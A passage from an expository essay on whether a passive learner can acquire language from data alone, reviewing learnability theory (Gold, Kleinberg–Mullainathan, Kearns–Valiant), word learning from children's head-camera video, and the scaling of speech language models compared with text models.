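| Short video clips compressed to 16 × 16 × 16 codes | 0.9 GB | 208 GB | 0.45% |

The formula gives text about 12 times as much estimated structure as video. An hour of video takes about 90 times as many tokens as its transcript, but using 90 times as many video tokens would increase the estimated structure only about 3.6 times, to 3.3 gigabytes. Compressing images nearly triples their estimated structure, probably because it removes some fine detail and lets the model focus on what the picture shows.

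These numbers are rough because they come from the quick method, which tends to overestimate, and from fitted curves extrapolated a long way. The video tokens represent tiny pictures without sound, so the numbers are weak evidence about footage of people talking. At most, they show that a learner with a fixed amount of computing power will get much less general structure from a token of raw imagery than from a token of text.

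In the same model, the structure extracted from text grows roughly as computation to the power 0.19 while computation is the main constraint, so ten times the computation extracts about 55 percent more structure. Eventually the size of the dataset becomes the limit, and further computation adds almost nothing.

### What high epiplexity leaves open

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, regardless of what that structure is about. Eleven gigabytes of structure learned from text might include a great deal about how people change their minds, or it might be mostly about spelling, sport and computer code. Finzi and colleagues say that a high value doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task.

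The evidence that higher epiplexity often helps is suggestive. It comes from an earlier experiment that trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens. One method of choosing the data favoured text on which the loss was falling fastest, and it led to higher epiplexity and better average results on seven tasks. But choosing such text increases the area under the loss curve almost by design, so this is weak evidence that epiplexity itself caused the improvement.

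Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, applies the idea to markets and concludes that an investor should care about a narrower quantity, which is how much the data improve predictions of one chosen target after subtracting the length of the model's description. The same goes for persuasion, where the target would be how a listener's opinion changes. He also stresses that the result depends on how the data are represented, as it does for the plain and encrypted corpus.

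*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) instead uses the word to mean the amount of information that a learner's internal state carries about the hidden structure of its environment. This is closer to what grounding requires, because a long program could describe patterns among words without containing much information about the things they refer to. But researchers have to specify the hidden structure before they can measure how much information the learner has about it. When they can't, the paper uses the definition by Finzi and colleagues.

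Theory is little help in estimating how much structure English contains. Finzi and colleagues could prove only that, for some data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, and the logarithm grows very slowly. The much larger values for text come from measurement.

### Identifying a language from correct sentences

Older theory deals with language more directly. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Mark Gold asked whether a learner that encounters only correct sentences could work out exactly which language the sentences came from.

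He treated a language as a set of strings and learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows. It then reveals the language's sentences one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. After every sentence, the learner guesses a language from the list. It wins if, from some point on, every guess is right. It can use unlimited computation, but it gets no examples of incorrect sentences, no feedback and no chance to ask questions.

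Gold proved that no learner can always identify a language from examples of its strings alone, even when the candidates are limited to the regular languages. A regular language is one that can be recognized by a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain the difficulty using sets of integers instead of sentences. Suppose the list of possible answers contains the set of all integers and, for every integer s, the set of integers from −s upwards. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting. The learner must eventually guess "everything from 0 upwards", since that may be the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and keeps counting until the learner guesses "everything from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Every integer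 is eventually revealed, so the correct answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely many times.

A learner that always guessed "all integers" would be wrong if the true set began at 0, and no example would ever expose the mistake. Similarly, no correct sentence would contradict a child's belief that English allows "goed" as well as "went". A faster computer wouldn't fix either mistake, because the examples lack the information needed to correct it.

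Gold knew that children do learn languages, and suggested three possible explanations. The set of possible human languages may be much smaller than grammarians had assumed, children may get corrections in a form nobody had noticed, or the sentences they hear may not arrive in an arbitrary order.

Real speakers don't choose their sentences to mislead a learner, and if sentences arrive at random with stable frequencies, the absence of a form is evidence against it. Suppose English speakers did use "goed" one time in a hundred. The chance of hearing a thousand past tenses of "go" without it would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. James Horning showed in his 1969 thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, that a learner can use such evidence to identify a large class of probabilistic grammars. The data therefore contain enough information, but his method works through the possible grammars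 one by one, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

### Producing a language without identifying it

People don't need to identify a language exactly to speak it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary but gave the learner an easier task. From some point on, everything it produces must be a correct sentence it hasn't yet seen. They proved this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including the list of all infinite languages that a grammar or computer program could define.

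This is trivial with the integers because the learner can always name a number one higher than the largest it has seen. That number will be correct whether the set starts at 0, starts at −1 or has no lowest number.

In the general case, a learner that generates from the first language on the list that fits all the examples can get stuck on one that is too large. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore call a language critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. Each critical language thus lies inside the critical ones before it.

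Suppose the true language is number 40 on the list. Any of the first 39 that doesn't contain all of it lacks some true sentence, and the adversary must eventually reveal that sentence, which eliminates the candidate. Once all such candidates are gone, number 40 is critical, and every critical language further down the list contains only sentences from it. So at step t the learner generates from the last critical language among the first t. From some point on, every sentence it produces is correct, though it never finds out which language is the true one or when it stopped making mistakes.

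To avoid errors, the learner may restrict itself to smaller and smaller parts of the language, which reduces the variety of what it produces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether any method could avoid this loss. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) reports that, for a large family of language models, combining correctness with full coverage is impossible on most lists of languages. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) describes this result as resolving the open question for those models.

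Under the theorem, a passive learner could become fluent without ever knowing the exact rules, but only in the sense of producing well-formed strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts, where the learner has to continue a given string correctly, but a correct continuation can still be useless or false. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could pass this test and still be unable to help someone facing a bear.

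The theorem also doesn't limit the learner's time or memory. If the list is finite, a fixed number of different examples is enough, but for an infinite list the learner might need longer than the age of the universe. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) adds a memory limit to the problem. Such a limit can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. For example, a learner might be given random strings of 100 bits, each with a label showing whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd. If it can store a little over a hundred strings, it can find the secret set with simple algebra. But Ran Raz proved in 2018, as Finzi and colleagues recount, that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the string length needs exponentially many examples.

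### When there are enough examples but too little computation

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant studied how much computation learning requires. Unlike Gold's learner, theirs gets negative examples as well as positive ones. It receives random strings, each labeled to show whether a hidden automaton accepts it. It only needs to predict new labels slightly better than chance, not identify the automaton. But it has to do this in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, whatever distribution the strings come from.

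They proved that no method can do this for all finite automata if certain problems underlying modern cryptography, such as factoring large numbers of a particular kind, are hard. The proof turns a cipher into a learning problem. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt messages but only the owner of a secret key can read them. An outsider can therefore produce unlimited training examples by encrypting random bits, with each encrypted message as the string and the original bit as its label. A learner that could predict the labels of new messages would break the cipher.

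The last step is to show that an automaton can produce those labels. Kearns and Valiant do some of the arithmetic in advance and include the results in the examples, so that a fairly small logical formula can do the rest of the decryption. An automaton can evaluate the formula if each example repeats the message many times.

The obstacle here is computation rather than a lack of information. An automaton with 1,000 states that reads zeros and ones takes about 21,000 bits to describe. By a standard bound, about 150,000 random examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited computing power to find one that is very probably at least 90 percent accurate. It could test every automaton of that size against the examples, but a learner with limited computing power could not, because there are about 2^21,000 of them.

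Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gives an efficient method for learning any finite automaton when the learner can ask questions. The learner can ask whether strings it chooses belong to the language, and can submit a guess and receive a counterexample if it is wrong. For this family of languages, asking questions can make learning feasible when it would otherwise take an impossible amount of computation. This is the clearest theoretical reason to think that a passive learner could be at a serious disadvantage.

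### Languages that children can learn

Kearns and Valiant's theorem gives no reason to think that English grammar is among the hard cases. The theorem concerns the hardest automata in a very large family, which are built around a secret key, and nobody speaks a language built that way. Every living language has been learned by many generations of small children, and features that children couldn't learn would have disappeared.

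This seems right for grammar, but it doesn't settle whether a machine with only recordings could learn a language. Languages have adapted to learners with human brains who can point at things and ask what they are. What is easy for a child could still take a lot of computation for a learner that is built differently and can't ask questions.

The selection also acts much more on the language itself than on what people say with it. A negotiator has good reason to make their real intentions hard to work out, and even an honest speaker leaves out most of what they know. Worst-case results may therefore matter more for understanding people than for learning grammar. Still, people guess one another's intentions fairly well in everyday life, which suggests that most intentions are far less well hidden than a cryptographic key.

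## Learning words from video recorded by children's head cameras

A child who hears "ball" for the first time can't tell whether the word refers to the toy, its colour, the way it rolls or the dog chasing it. Video shows the ball, unlike the text that reached Bender and Koller's octopus. Several research groups have trained models on recordings from cameras that small children wore on their heads, to see whether a learner that only watches can work out which words refer to which things.

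### How a model links words to pictures

Cross-situational learning is the idea that children work out what a word refers to by keeping track of which objects are present when they hear it. If a parent says "ball" near a ball and a shoe on Monday, and near a ball and a cup on Tuesday, only the ball was there both times. Over many occasions, the object that appears most consistently with a word becomes the best guess at its meaning.

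Adults and children can learn words this way in the laboratory. Critics doubted that it would work at home, where rooms are cluttered and people often talk about things that aren't there. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* that older computer models couldn't settle the dispute because researchers gave them tidy lists of the objects in each scene instead of the scene itself.

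A contrastive vision-language model applies the same idea to real images. Its vision encoder turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another part turns an utterance into a list of the same length, so the model can calculate how similar the lists are. Training makes the lists more similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and less similar when they didn't.

The model does this in batches of N pairs. For each frame, it calculates a similarity s to every utterance in the batch. If s₁ belongs to the utterance that somebody actually spoke at that moment, the model gives it the probability

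p = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)].

The error is −log p, as in a language model. τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. If a frame has a similarity of 0.3 to the correct utterance and 0.2 to the only other utterance, and τ is 0.07, the correct utterance gets a probability of 0.81 and the error is 0.21. The model makes the same calculation in the other direction, from each utterance to the frames, and averages the two errors.

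Nobody tells the model which word in "do you want the ball" matters, or which part of the picture it refers to. But "ball" keeps occurring with frames that show a ball, so the numbers that represent the word move towards those that represent pictures of balls. "Want" occurs with all kinds of frames, so its numbers don't move consistently towards those of any one kind of picture.

To test the model, researchers give it a word and four images and check whether it rates the right image as most similar to the word. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

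### One child, then three

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one child aged 6 to 25 months, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours in that period. The video provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances transcribed by people. The vision encoder had learned only from the same child's recordings.

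They tested the model on 22 things that the child often saw and heard about, and compared it with three others:

| Model | Correct on 22 familiar concepts |
|---|---|
| Trained on the child's frames and utterances | 61.6% |
| Same data, but with frames and utterances paired at random | 26.7% |
| Same data, but with an untrained vision encoder | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images and texts from the web | 66.7% |

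The model trained on random pairs had the same frames and sentences as the original model but scored close to chance. The original model must therefore have learned its words from which frames and sentences occurred together. It also scored within about five points of CLIP, which was trained on far more data.

The gap was much wider on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, where the model scored 34.7 percent and CLIP 99.4 percent. If a model has learned a share k of the words and picks at random for the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34.7 percent therefore corresponds to having learned only about 13 percent of the words. Some of those words had occurred only three times in training.

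Coincidences can also mislead a learner. In this child's recordings, people mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the model associated the word with sand. A learner that could hold up a hand and ask would resolve the confusion immediately, but a passive learner needs a recording in which somebody says "hand" in another setting.

Results from one child might be a fluke, so *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from all three children in the same collection, SAYCam. It used automatic transcripts and trained a separate model for each child. On 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The parents of the child whose model scored lowest often talked to each other about things that weren't in view.

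They also trained the first child's model on about 3.5 times as much data as the original had used. It scored 63.2 percent on the 22 concepts, hardly better than before. Even CLIP scored only 66.7 percent on this test, so there wasn't much room to improve, and the small gain is weak evidence that more video is of little use.

### Scaling up to 48 children

Frank and colleagues used a much larger collection called BabyView. Their 2,441 hours of mostly English video from 48 children gave them 1.69 million pairs of frames and utterances. They also separated two problems that a child faces at the same time, learning to see and learning what words refer to. They trained the vision encoders first and then froze them, so the second stage of training adjusted only the numbers for each word and a small layer connecting words to images.

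Some of the encoders had learned from about 1.7 billion images from the internet, and others only from BabyView frames. Both kinds learned without labels or captions.

With the largest internet-trained encoder, the model scored 81.6 percent on photographs of 60 common objects, which corresponds to knowing about three-quarters of the words. Scores were far lower with encoders trained on BabyView, and similar to those in the earlier studies, but they were above chance when there was enough data.

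The internet-trained encoders may have done better because the test photographs looked like internet images. Frank and colleagues therefore built a second test from BabyView frames, using the videos they had left out because the families weren't speaking English. The internet-trained encoders still did much better.

All the encoders, including the BabyView ones, could sort the clean test photographs almost perfectly when they compared each one with the average image for its category. This test was easy, since the average apparently included the photograph being sorted, but the result still suggests that the BabyView encoders had most trouble with the cluttered scenes in which the words had to be learned.

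Both conditions used the same recordings and transcripts, so the data must contain enough information to link most of these nouns to objects, but the models with weaker vision failed to extract it. The number of children recorded made little difference when the total amount of data stayed the same. Letting the model search frames up to five seconds before or after an utterance helped only a little, mainly with the internet-trained encoders.

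The paper doesn't report the total computation, but it can be roughly estimated. If each frame is 224 by 224 pixels, the largest encoder, which has 304 million parameters, divides it into 196 patches. Running this encoder once over 1.69 million frames then takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and learning the words adds about 1 percent. A single training pass over 1.7 billion images with an encoder of this size would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 3,000 times as much. Learning to see therefore accounts for nearly all of the computation, though even this pass would take about 60,000 times less computation than training Llama 3 405B.

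### Most speech isn't about what is in view

An utterance is referentially aligned if it refers to something visible in the video at that moment. For example, "There's your green chair" is aligned if the chair is in the frame, but "When we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows" is not aligned if no cows are in the frame.

Frank and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to rate every pair of frame and utterance, and it rated about 10 percent as aligned. Comparison with human ratings of 1,500 frames suggested the true figure was nearer 16 percent. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had used CLIP's similarity scores on an earlier part of the collection and found strong alignment in 12.64 percent of utterances. The figure was closer to 8 percent for some families and 16 percent for others.

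Frank and colleagues' best model scored 88.8 percent when trained on only the aligned pairs and 81.6 percent when trained on the whole collection. Training without the aligned pairs greatly reduced accuracy. Removing the same number of unaligned pairs, with similar nouns and sentence lengths, improved it slightly. About nine-tenths of the data was therefore of little or no use for this task.

The score of 88.8 percent doesn't show what an unaided learner could do, because Gemini, which had learned from far more data, picked out the useful examples. But the model that scored 81.6 percent learned most of the words without this help, from data that included all the irrelevant talk. Toddlers can narrow down the useful examples by paying close attention to what a speaker is looking at.

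Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of vision-language model only on 863 hours of BabyView video, and both performed near chance on tests of nouns, adjectives and grammar. The same kinds of model approached CLIP's performance when trained on a similar quantity of captioned photographs, so neither the amount of data nor the design of the models can explain the difference.

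Lin and colleagues measured alignment by comparing CLIP's similarity scores for the real pairs with its scores for shuffled ones. On their scale, 0 means the two sets of scores look identical and 1 means they don't overlap. BabyView scored 0.012, instructional videos 0.193 and the captioned photographs 0.916.

This is a stricter trial of learning from children's video alone than the one that produced 81.6 percent. It also used less than half as much video and a harder test, which included rare words and words other than nouns. But a passive learner can also use instructional videos, where people talk about what is on screen much more often than they do in video of toddlers' homes.

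### Seven months of experience

Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year. On that basis their collection represents

2,441 / 4,000 ≈ 0.61 years,

or a little over seven months. The 61 hours in the first study come to less than a week.

To compare children with the models, the researchers estimated children's test scores from parents' reports of which words their children knew, assuming that a child would guess whenever the word was unfamiliar. For example, if 40 percent of children at a given age know "spoon", their expected score for that word on a four-choice test is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55 percent. Forty of the 60 test words appeared in the parents' questionnaires.

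By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than the whole collection contains, but their parents report that they recognize few of these words. The best model scores well above children of that age. Children's scores rise sharply during the second year, while the model starts learning from a small amount of data but improves much more gradually.

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) includes a harder vocabulary test and compares models with children aged 5 to 12. The best model scored 48 percent, equivalent to knowing about 31 percent of the words. Some of the words never occurred in its training data, but that can't fully explain the low score, because 142 of the 159 test items appeared in the BabyView transcripts, although the model ignored words that occurred five times or fewer. The children's scores again rose much more steeply than the model's.

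Frank (2026) measures this difference in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. He analysed parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. Each hour of experience contributes the same amount if κ is 1, and later hours contribute more if κ is higher.

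Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the group of children. A child with a 10 percent chance of saying a word at 16 months would have a 54 percent chance at 20 months if κ were 10.6, but only a 12 percent chance if κ were 1. He also trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and the models' κ was about 1.

Children's word learning could accelerate because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, or because the words they already know help them work out new ones. Putting easier language first doesn't seem to produce the acceleration in models. Part of the effect may also come from what parents can observe, since a toddler who has understood "spoon" for months may only now be able to say it. Laboratory studies find signs of word comprehension as early as six to nine months.

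A model with this kind of learning curve won't necessarily learn more from later hours of video than from earlier ones, but it can process far more hours than any child lives through.

### Whether this is learning from video alone

All of these models received transcripts instead of audio, so a person or a speech recognizer had already divided the speech into words. Learning from audio without transcripts is a separate problem. Frank and colleagues also used labelled photographs of 117 other kinds of object to choose which version of the model to keep from training, which gave the model a little extra human guidance.

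The larger contribution was the vision encoder. The 1.7 billion images it was trained on are passive data, so a passive learner with internet access could use them. But looking at them all, at one per second, would take about 118 years of waking life. People had also selected the images, and photographs usually show their subject more clearly than video from a camera on a toddler's head. Frank and colleagues mention the possibility that evolution gives babies some equivalent of this training.

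Vong and colleagues point out that their model also benefits from the child's own actions and attention. For example, the child turns towards a ball or picks it up, and a parent responds by naming it. The model cannot influence these events, but it learns from a scene that another learner helped to create. The child's speech seems less important, since removing it from BabyView did no more harm than removing the same amount of speech at random.

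Models can also watch the same video repeatedly. Critics have objected that this makes them poor comparisons with children, who live through each day once. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained models on one child's SAYCam recordings in chronological order. With a single pass and no memory of earlier scenes, the standard method scored 27.5 percent on the 22 familiar concepts, barely above chance. A new method that stored and replayed earlier material scored 43.4 percent, though its visual memory could hold more than half of the video. Shuffling the data and going through it 400 times gave 57.3 percent. A machine that has the recordings can fairly rewatch them, but every pass takes more computation.

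These experiments are fairly good evidence that a passive learner can discover what many common nouns refer to if it also has many images from elsewhere. The evidence that it can do this from children's video alone is much weaker. The models that came closest to learning from such video alone learned some words from one child's recordings, but did poorly on new pictures and failed the broader tests.

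### Verbs, grammar and conversation

Even the best scores are for concrete nouns such as "ball" and "spoon". The model that scored 81.6 percent averages the numbers that represent the words in an utterance, so it can't distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", and more training would not teach it grammar. Vong and Lake tried language encoders that take word order into account and found no consistent benefit, but they tested them on single words, which was unlikely to reveal one.

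Verbs are a further problem because the models learn from still frames. A picture of a hand on a door doesn't show whether somebody is opening or closing it. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) instead used short clips from one child, which contain the movement that verbs describe. But its video encoders lost some of the detail needed for nouns, and recognized objects less well than image encoders that had learned from the same child. A standard video encoder classified about 59 percent of labelled frames correctly, compared with about 73 percent for the image encoders.

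Models can sometimes learn how words relate to one another better from text alone than from text paired with images. The similarities between nouns in Frank and colleagues' model had a correlation of 0.31 with adults' judgements of how related the words were. A simple model trained on only the text of the same utterances reached 0.45, though the images still added some information that the text lacked. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that images help most when there is little text, and that text-only models catch up when they have more text.

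No test in these studies requires a model to reply to a speaker or work out why the speaker said something. A parent who says "Where's your spoon?" may want the child to find it, or may be complaining that the child is eating with their fingers, but the model only has to pick out the picture of the spoon.

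## Learning a language from sound without text

The head-camera models worked from transcripts. A learner without transcripts must find words in a continuous sound wave with few pauses between them, and no two recordings of a word are identical. Children manage this, including those who grow up speaking one of the many languages with no written form.

A speech language model learns to predict sound units from raw audio, in the simplest case without any written text. Kushal Lakhotia and colleagues at Meta built an influential early version in 2021. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), Cuervo and Marxer were the first to estimate how much computation this approach would need to match models that learn from text.

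### From a sound wave to a prediction

An encoder first turns the sound wave into a list of numbers for each short slice of time. Cuervo and Marxer used HuBERT, an encoder that learns from audio by predicting what is in hidden stretches of a recording. Slices that sound alike get similar lists.

Each slice in their setup lasts a twenty-fifth of a second. A clustering procedure sorts the lists into 500 groups and replaces each slice with its group's number, so a recording becomes a sequence of sound units such as 41, 307, 12, 88. Nobody decides what the units stand for, but they mostly reflect differences in pronunciation, and most are shorter than a syllable.

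A language model then learns to predict the next unit from the earlier ones, as a text model predicts the next piece of a word. Another program can turn the predicted units back into sound, so the system can continue a recording aloud.

Cuervo and Marxer's 53,000 hours of audiobooks became 3.74 billion units, or about 70,000 an hour, roughly six times as many tokens as a transcript would need. Their best model had 823 million parameters and processed 82 billion units, going through much of the data several times. By the usual rule, that took

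6 × (8.23 × 10^8) × (8.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP,

roughly a 90,000th of the computation behind Llama 3 405B.

The model never processed any text, but 72,000 of its 160,000 hours of audio came from a speech synthesizer reading very simple stories. Cuervo and Marxer added these stories because their models could process only about a dozen sentences at once, while the plot of an audiobook runs over many pages. With equal amounts of data, models trained on the synthetic stories did better on story tests than models trained on audiobooks, even when the test used unfamiliar voices. The data are still passive, but somebody had to write the stories and build the synthesizer.

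### Testing vocabulary, grammar and story sense

The standard tests give the model two recordings and check which one it assigns the higher probability. Random guessing scores 50 percent on average. These tests suit a passive learner well because a model that only predicts can take them without learning to follow instructions.

The vocabulary test pairs a real word with a plausible-sounding invented one, such as "manufacturer" and "manifelturer" (*ZeroSyl*, 2026). The grammar test pairs a correct sentence with a slightly altered, incorrect one. In the story test, the model receives four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and needs some common sense to prefer the right one. The topic test is an easier version in which the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, so the model can often pick the right one from its subject alone.

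Cuervo and Marxer compared their best model with Pythia 6.9B, a text model that took the same tests in writing, and with human scores from earlier work:

| | Grammar | Topic | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best speech model | 61.3% | 78.0% | 56.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B, on text | 80.0% | 97.5% | 76.2% |
| Humans | not reported | 90.2% | 79.9% |

After correction for guessing, as in the head-camera tests, the speech model scored about 23 percent on grammar and 13 percent on stories, while Pythia scored 60 and 52 percent. The speech model was much better at staying on topic, which depends more on which words tend to occur together.

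### What three orders of magnitude means

Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 speech models of different sizes and found that their scores improved predictably with computation. They fitted each score Q to a curve

Q ∝ C^γ,

where C is the computation used in training. For grammar, γ was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models.

Suppose a text model and a speech model both score 55 percent on grammar, and both then get ten times the computation. The text model's score rises to 55 × 10^0.066 ≈ 64 percent, but the speech model's rises only to 55 × 10^0.021 ≈ 58 percent. To reach 64 percent as well, the speech model would need

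10^(0.066/0.021) = 10^3.14 ≈ 1,400

times its original computation. This is where the estimate of "up to three orders of magnitude" comes from. Grammar is the worst case, since the same calculation gives a factor of about 500 for the story test and 36 for the topic test.

The curves in Cuervo and Marxer's paper imply that the disadvantage of speech models grows with scale, although the paper describes speech models as if they needed a fixed multiple of a text model's computation. If a text model's computation increases by a factor of 100, a speech model's must increase by a factor of 100^3.14, or about two million, for the same progress in grammar.

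If the speech curve continues, going from the best model's 61.3 percent to Pythia's 80 percent would take about 320,000 times the computation, or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is around three times the computation used to train Llama 3 405B and ten thousand times that used to train Pythia 6.9B. The estimate is very sensitive to the exponent γ. If γ were 0.025 instead of 0.021, the factor would be 42,000.

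Cuervo and Marxer consider such extrapolations optimistic because scores improve more slowly as they approach their maximum. They also note that the Pythia models were probably trained on more data than was efficient for their size, so a better comparison would make the speech models look even worse. A power law is poorly suited to a score that starts at 50 percent, the result of guessing, and can't exceed 100. The curves are good evidence that this generation of speech models improved slowly, but weak evidence about what it would take to reach any particular level.

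### Why sound is harder to learn from

Speech models could be at a disadvantage because their sequences are longer, because voices vary, or because their units represent pronunciation instead of words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, separated these explanations by changing text into speech one step at a time. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks in several forms:

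| Form of the data | Tokens per second | Vocabulary | Grammar | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cut into pieces of words | 4.5 | 85.1% | 74.9% | 73.6% |
| Phones (individual speech sounds) | 10 | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% |
| Phones repeated for as long as they last | 50 | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| HuBERT units | 50 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Phones grouped into larger pieces did nearly as well as text, with 70.9 percent on the topic test, so representing pronunciation instead of spelling does little harm. Repeating each phone for its full duration hurt grammar and topic scores but not vocabulary scores. Switching to HuBERT units, which come from real sound, reduced vocabulary scores almost to chance. In the phone versions, a word nearly always has the same sequence of symbols, but in HuBERT units the sequence changes with the speaker, the speed and the tone of voice, so the model has to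 learn that many different sequences are the same word.

The collapse in vocabulary probably overstates the problem. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, trained a model from scratch on units from a different encoder and got 72.1 percent on the vocabulary test without using text. The choice of units evidently matters a great deal, and Wang and colleagues tested only one kind. They also got their phones from a program that aligned the recordings with transcripts, so the phones were cleaner than any a learner would find unaided.

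When Manakul and colleagues added tokens for the fine acoustic detail of each recording, the vocabulary score fell to 59.0 percent and the grammar score fell from 58.6 to 50.9 percent. This fits the idea that detail about voices interferes with learning words. But the model with acoustic detail used up to eight times as many tokens for each second of sound. Since both models trained on 30 billion tokens, it also learned from much less speech.

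Shortening the sequences isn't enough on its own. Cuervo and Marxer merged units that often occur together, which cut the data from 10.9 to 6.3 billion tokens. The models' scores then improved more slowly as computation increased, and on the story test they hardly improved at all. Cuervo and Marxer had no explanation for this. It may be because merging inconsistent units gives a single word even more possible spellings.

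All of these obstacles make it hard to extract the words from the recordings. The words are there, since a person who knows the language can hear them, so more computation or better units should help.

### Better units without text

*ZeroSyl* uses an existing speech encoder to look for units about the size of a syllable, without transcripts. A language model trained on 6,000 hours of audiobooks converted to these units scored 68.0 percent on the topic test, better than the other unit systems in the comparison. *SpidR* (2025) improved the encoder itself, again without text. It also included a comparison with a text model trained on the same books that the speakers were reading. The text model still scored higher and gained more from additional data, especially on the topic test.

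Systems meant to find syllables can learn to distinguish speakers instead. Komatsu, Kawakita and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization*, examined an earlier system that sorted whole utterances into unlabelled categories. Knowing an utterance's category removed 61 percent of the uncertainty about who was speaking, so the system had largely learned to recognize voices. They changed the apparent sex of each voice and trained the encoder to give the altered recording the same representation as the original. This made the units match real syllables better and required no text. Their language model did use text, though, so its 7 percent improvement over an earlier system is weak evidence about learning from sound alone.

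*GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest text-free result. The paper argues that any single kind of unit forces a bad compromise, because short units preserve pronunciation but hide larger patterns, and coarse units do the opposite. Different layers of an encoder capture different kinds of information, so the system takes a separate stream of units from each of several layers. The language model combines the streams, predicts the next unit in each, and skips a moment only if no stream has changed.

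Higuchi and colleagues say that earlier speech models could need up to 10,000 times as much training data as text models to get comparable results, and that their method reduces this gap about 100-fold on the vocabulary, grammar and topic tests. Their largest experiments used models of up to 6.5 billion parameters and 6 million hours of speech, which would take a child about 1,500 years to hear.

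If the result holds up, most of the gap (about half on a logarithmic scale) came from how researchers had represented the sound. Cuervo and Marxer's curves would then describe the methods of 2024 rather than a limit on what speech contains. But the comparison comes from the system's developers, and a model can choose the better of two recordings without being able to hold a conversation.

### Gains that depend on text

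Most of the best-known systems take a shortcut by starting with a text model and teaching it to process sound. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) trained such models on sentences that switch between text and sound. A sentence might have "the cat" in text, the next few words in sound units and "the mat" in text again. To build these sentences, they needed transcripts showing when each word begins and ends.

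Their largest model scored 88.3 percent on the topic test and 66.7 percent on the story test, about ten points above Cuervo and Marxer's best model on each. Its training took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than twice as much as Cuervo and Marxer's, not counting the far larger amount used to train the original text model. Its grammar score was no better, at 59.8 percent compared with 61.3 percent.

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) calculated which tokens interleaved speech language models would predict if they stopped at each layer. In one model, for 62 percent of spoken words, the written word was among the ten most likely tokens at some layer, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. When it processed a recording of "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the written word "London" appeared among the middle layers' predictions.

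The figure was below 4 percent for models that started from a text model but had no mixed sentences, and about 2 percent for a model that had them but started from scratch. Models with more of this hidden transcription also tended to have more factual knowledge, though Sternberg and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that one causes the other. The most likely interpretation is that these models convert much of the speech to text and then use the knowledge already in the text model.

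Distillation uses text even more directly. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the same next words from a recording as a text model predicts from its transcript. Their 3-billion-parameter version averaged 72.0 percent on six spoken tests of language understanding, knowledge and reasoning, 4.6 points below the original text model's score on the same questions in writing. Several earlier systems had lost 18 to 26 points.

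These methods are clearly the better choice for building a voice assistant, but they provide little evidence about learning from sound alone, because most of the knowledge came from text. A passive learner with both recordings and text could combine them only if it had some way to match the two, which these methods did using transcripts.

### Sound and pictures together

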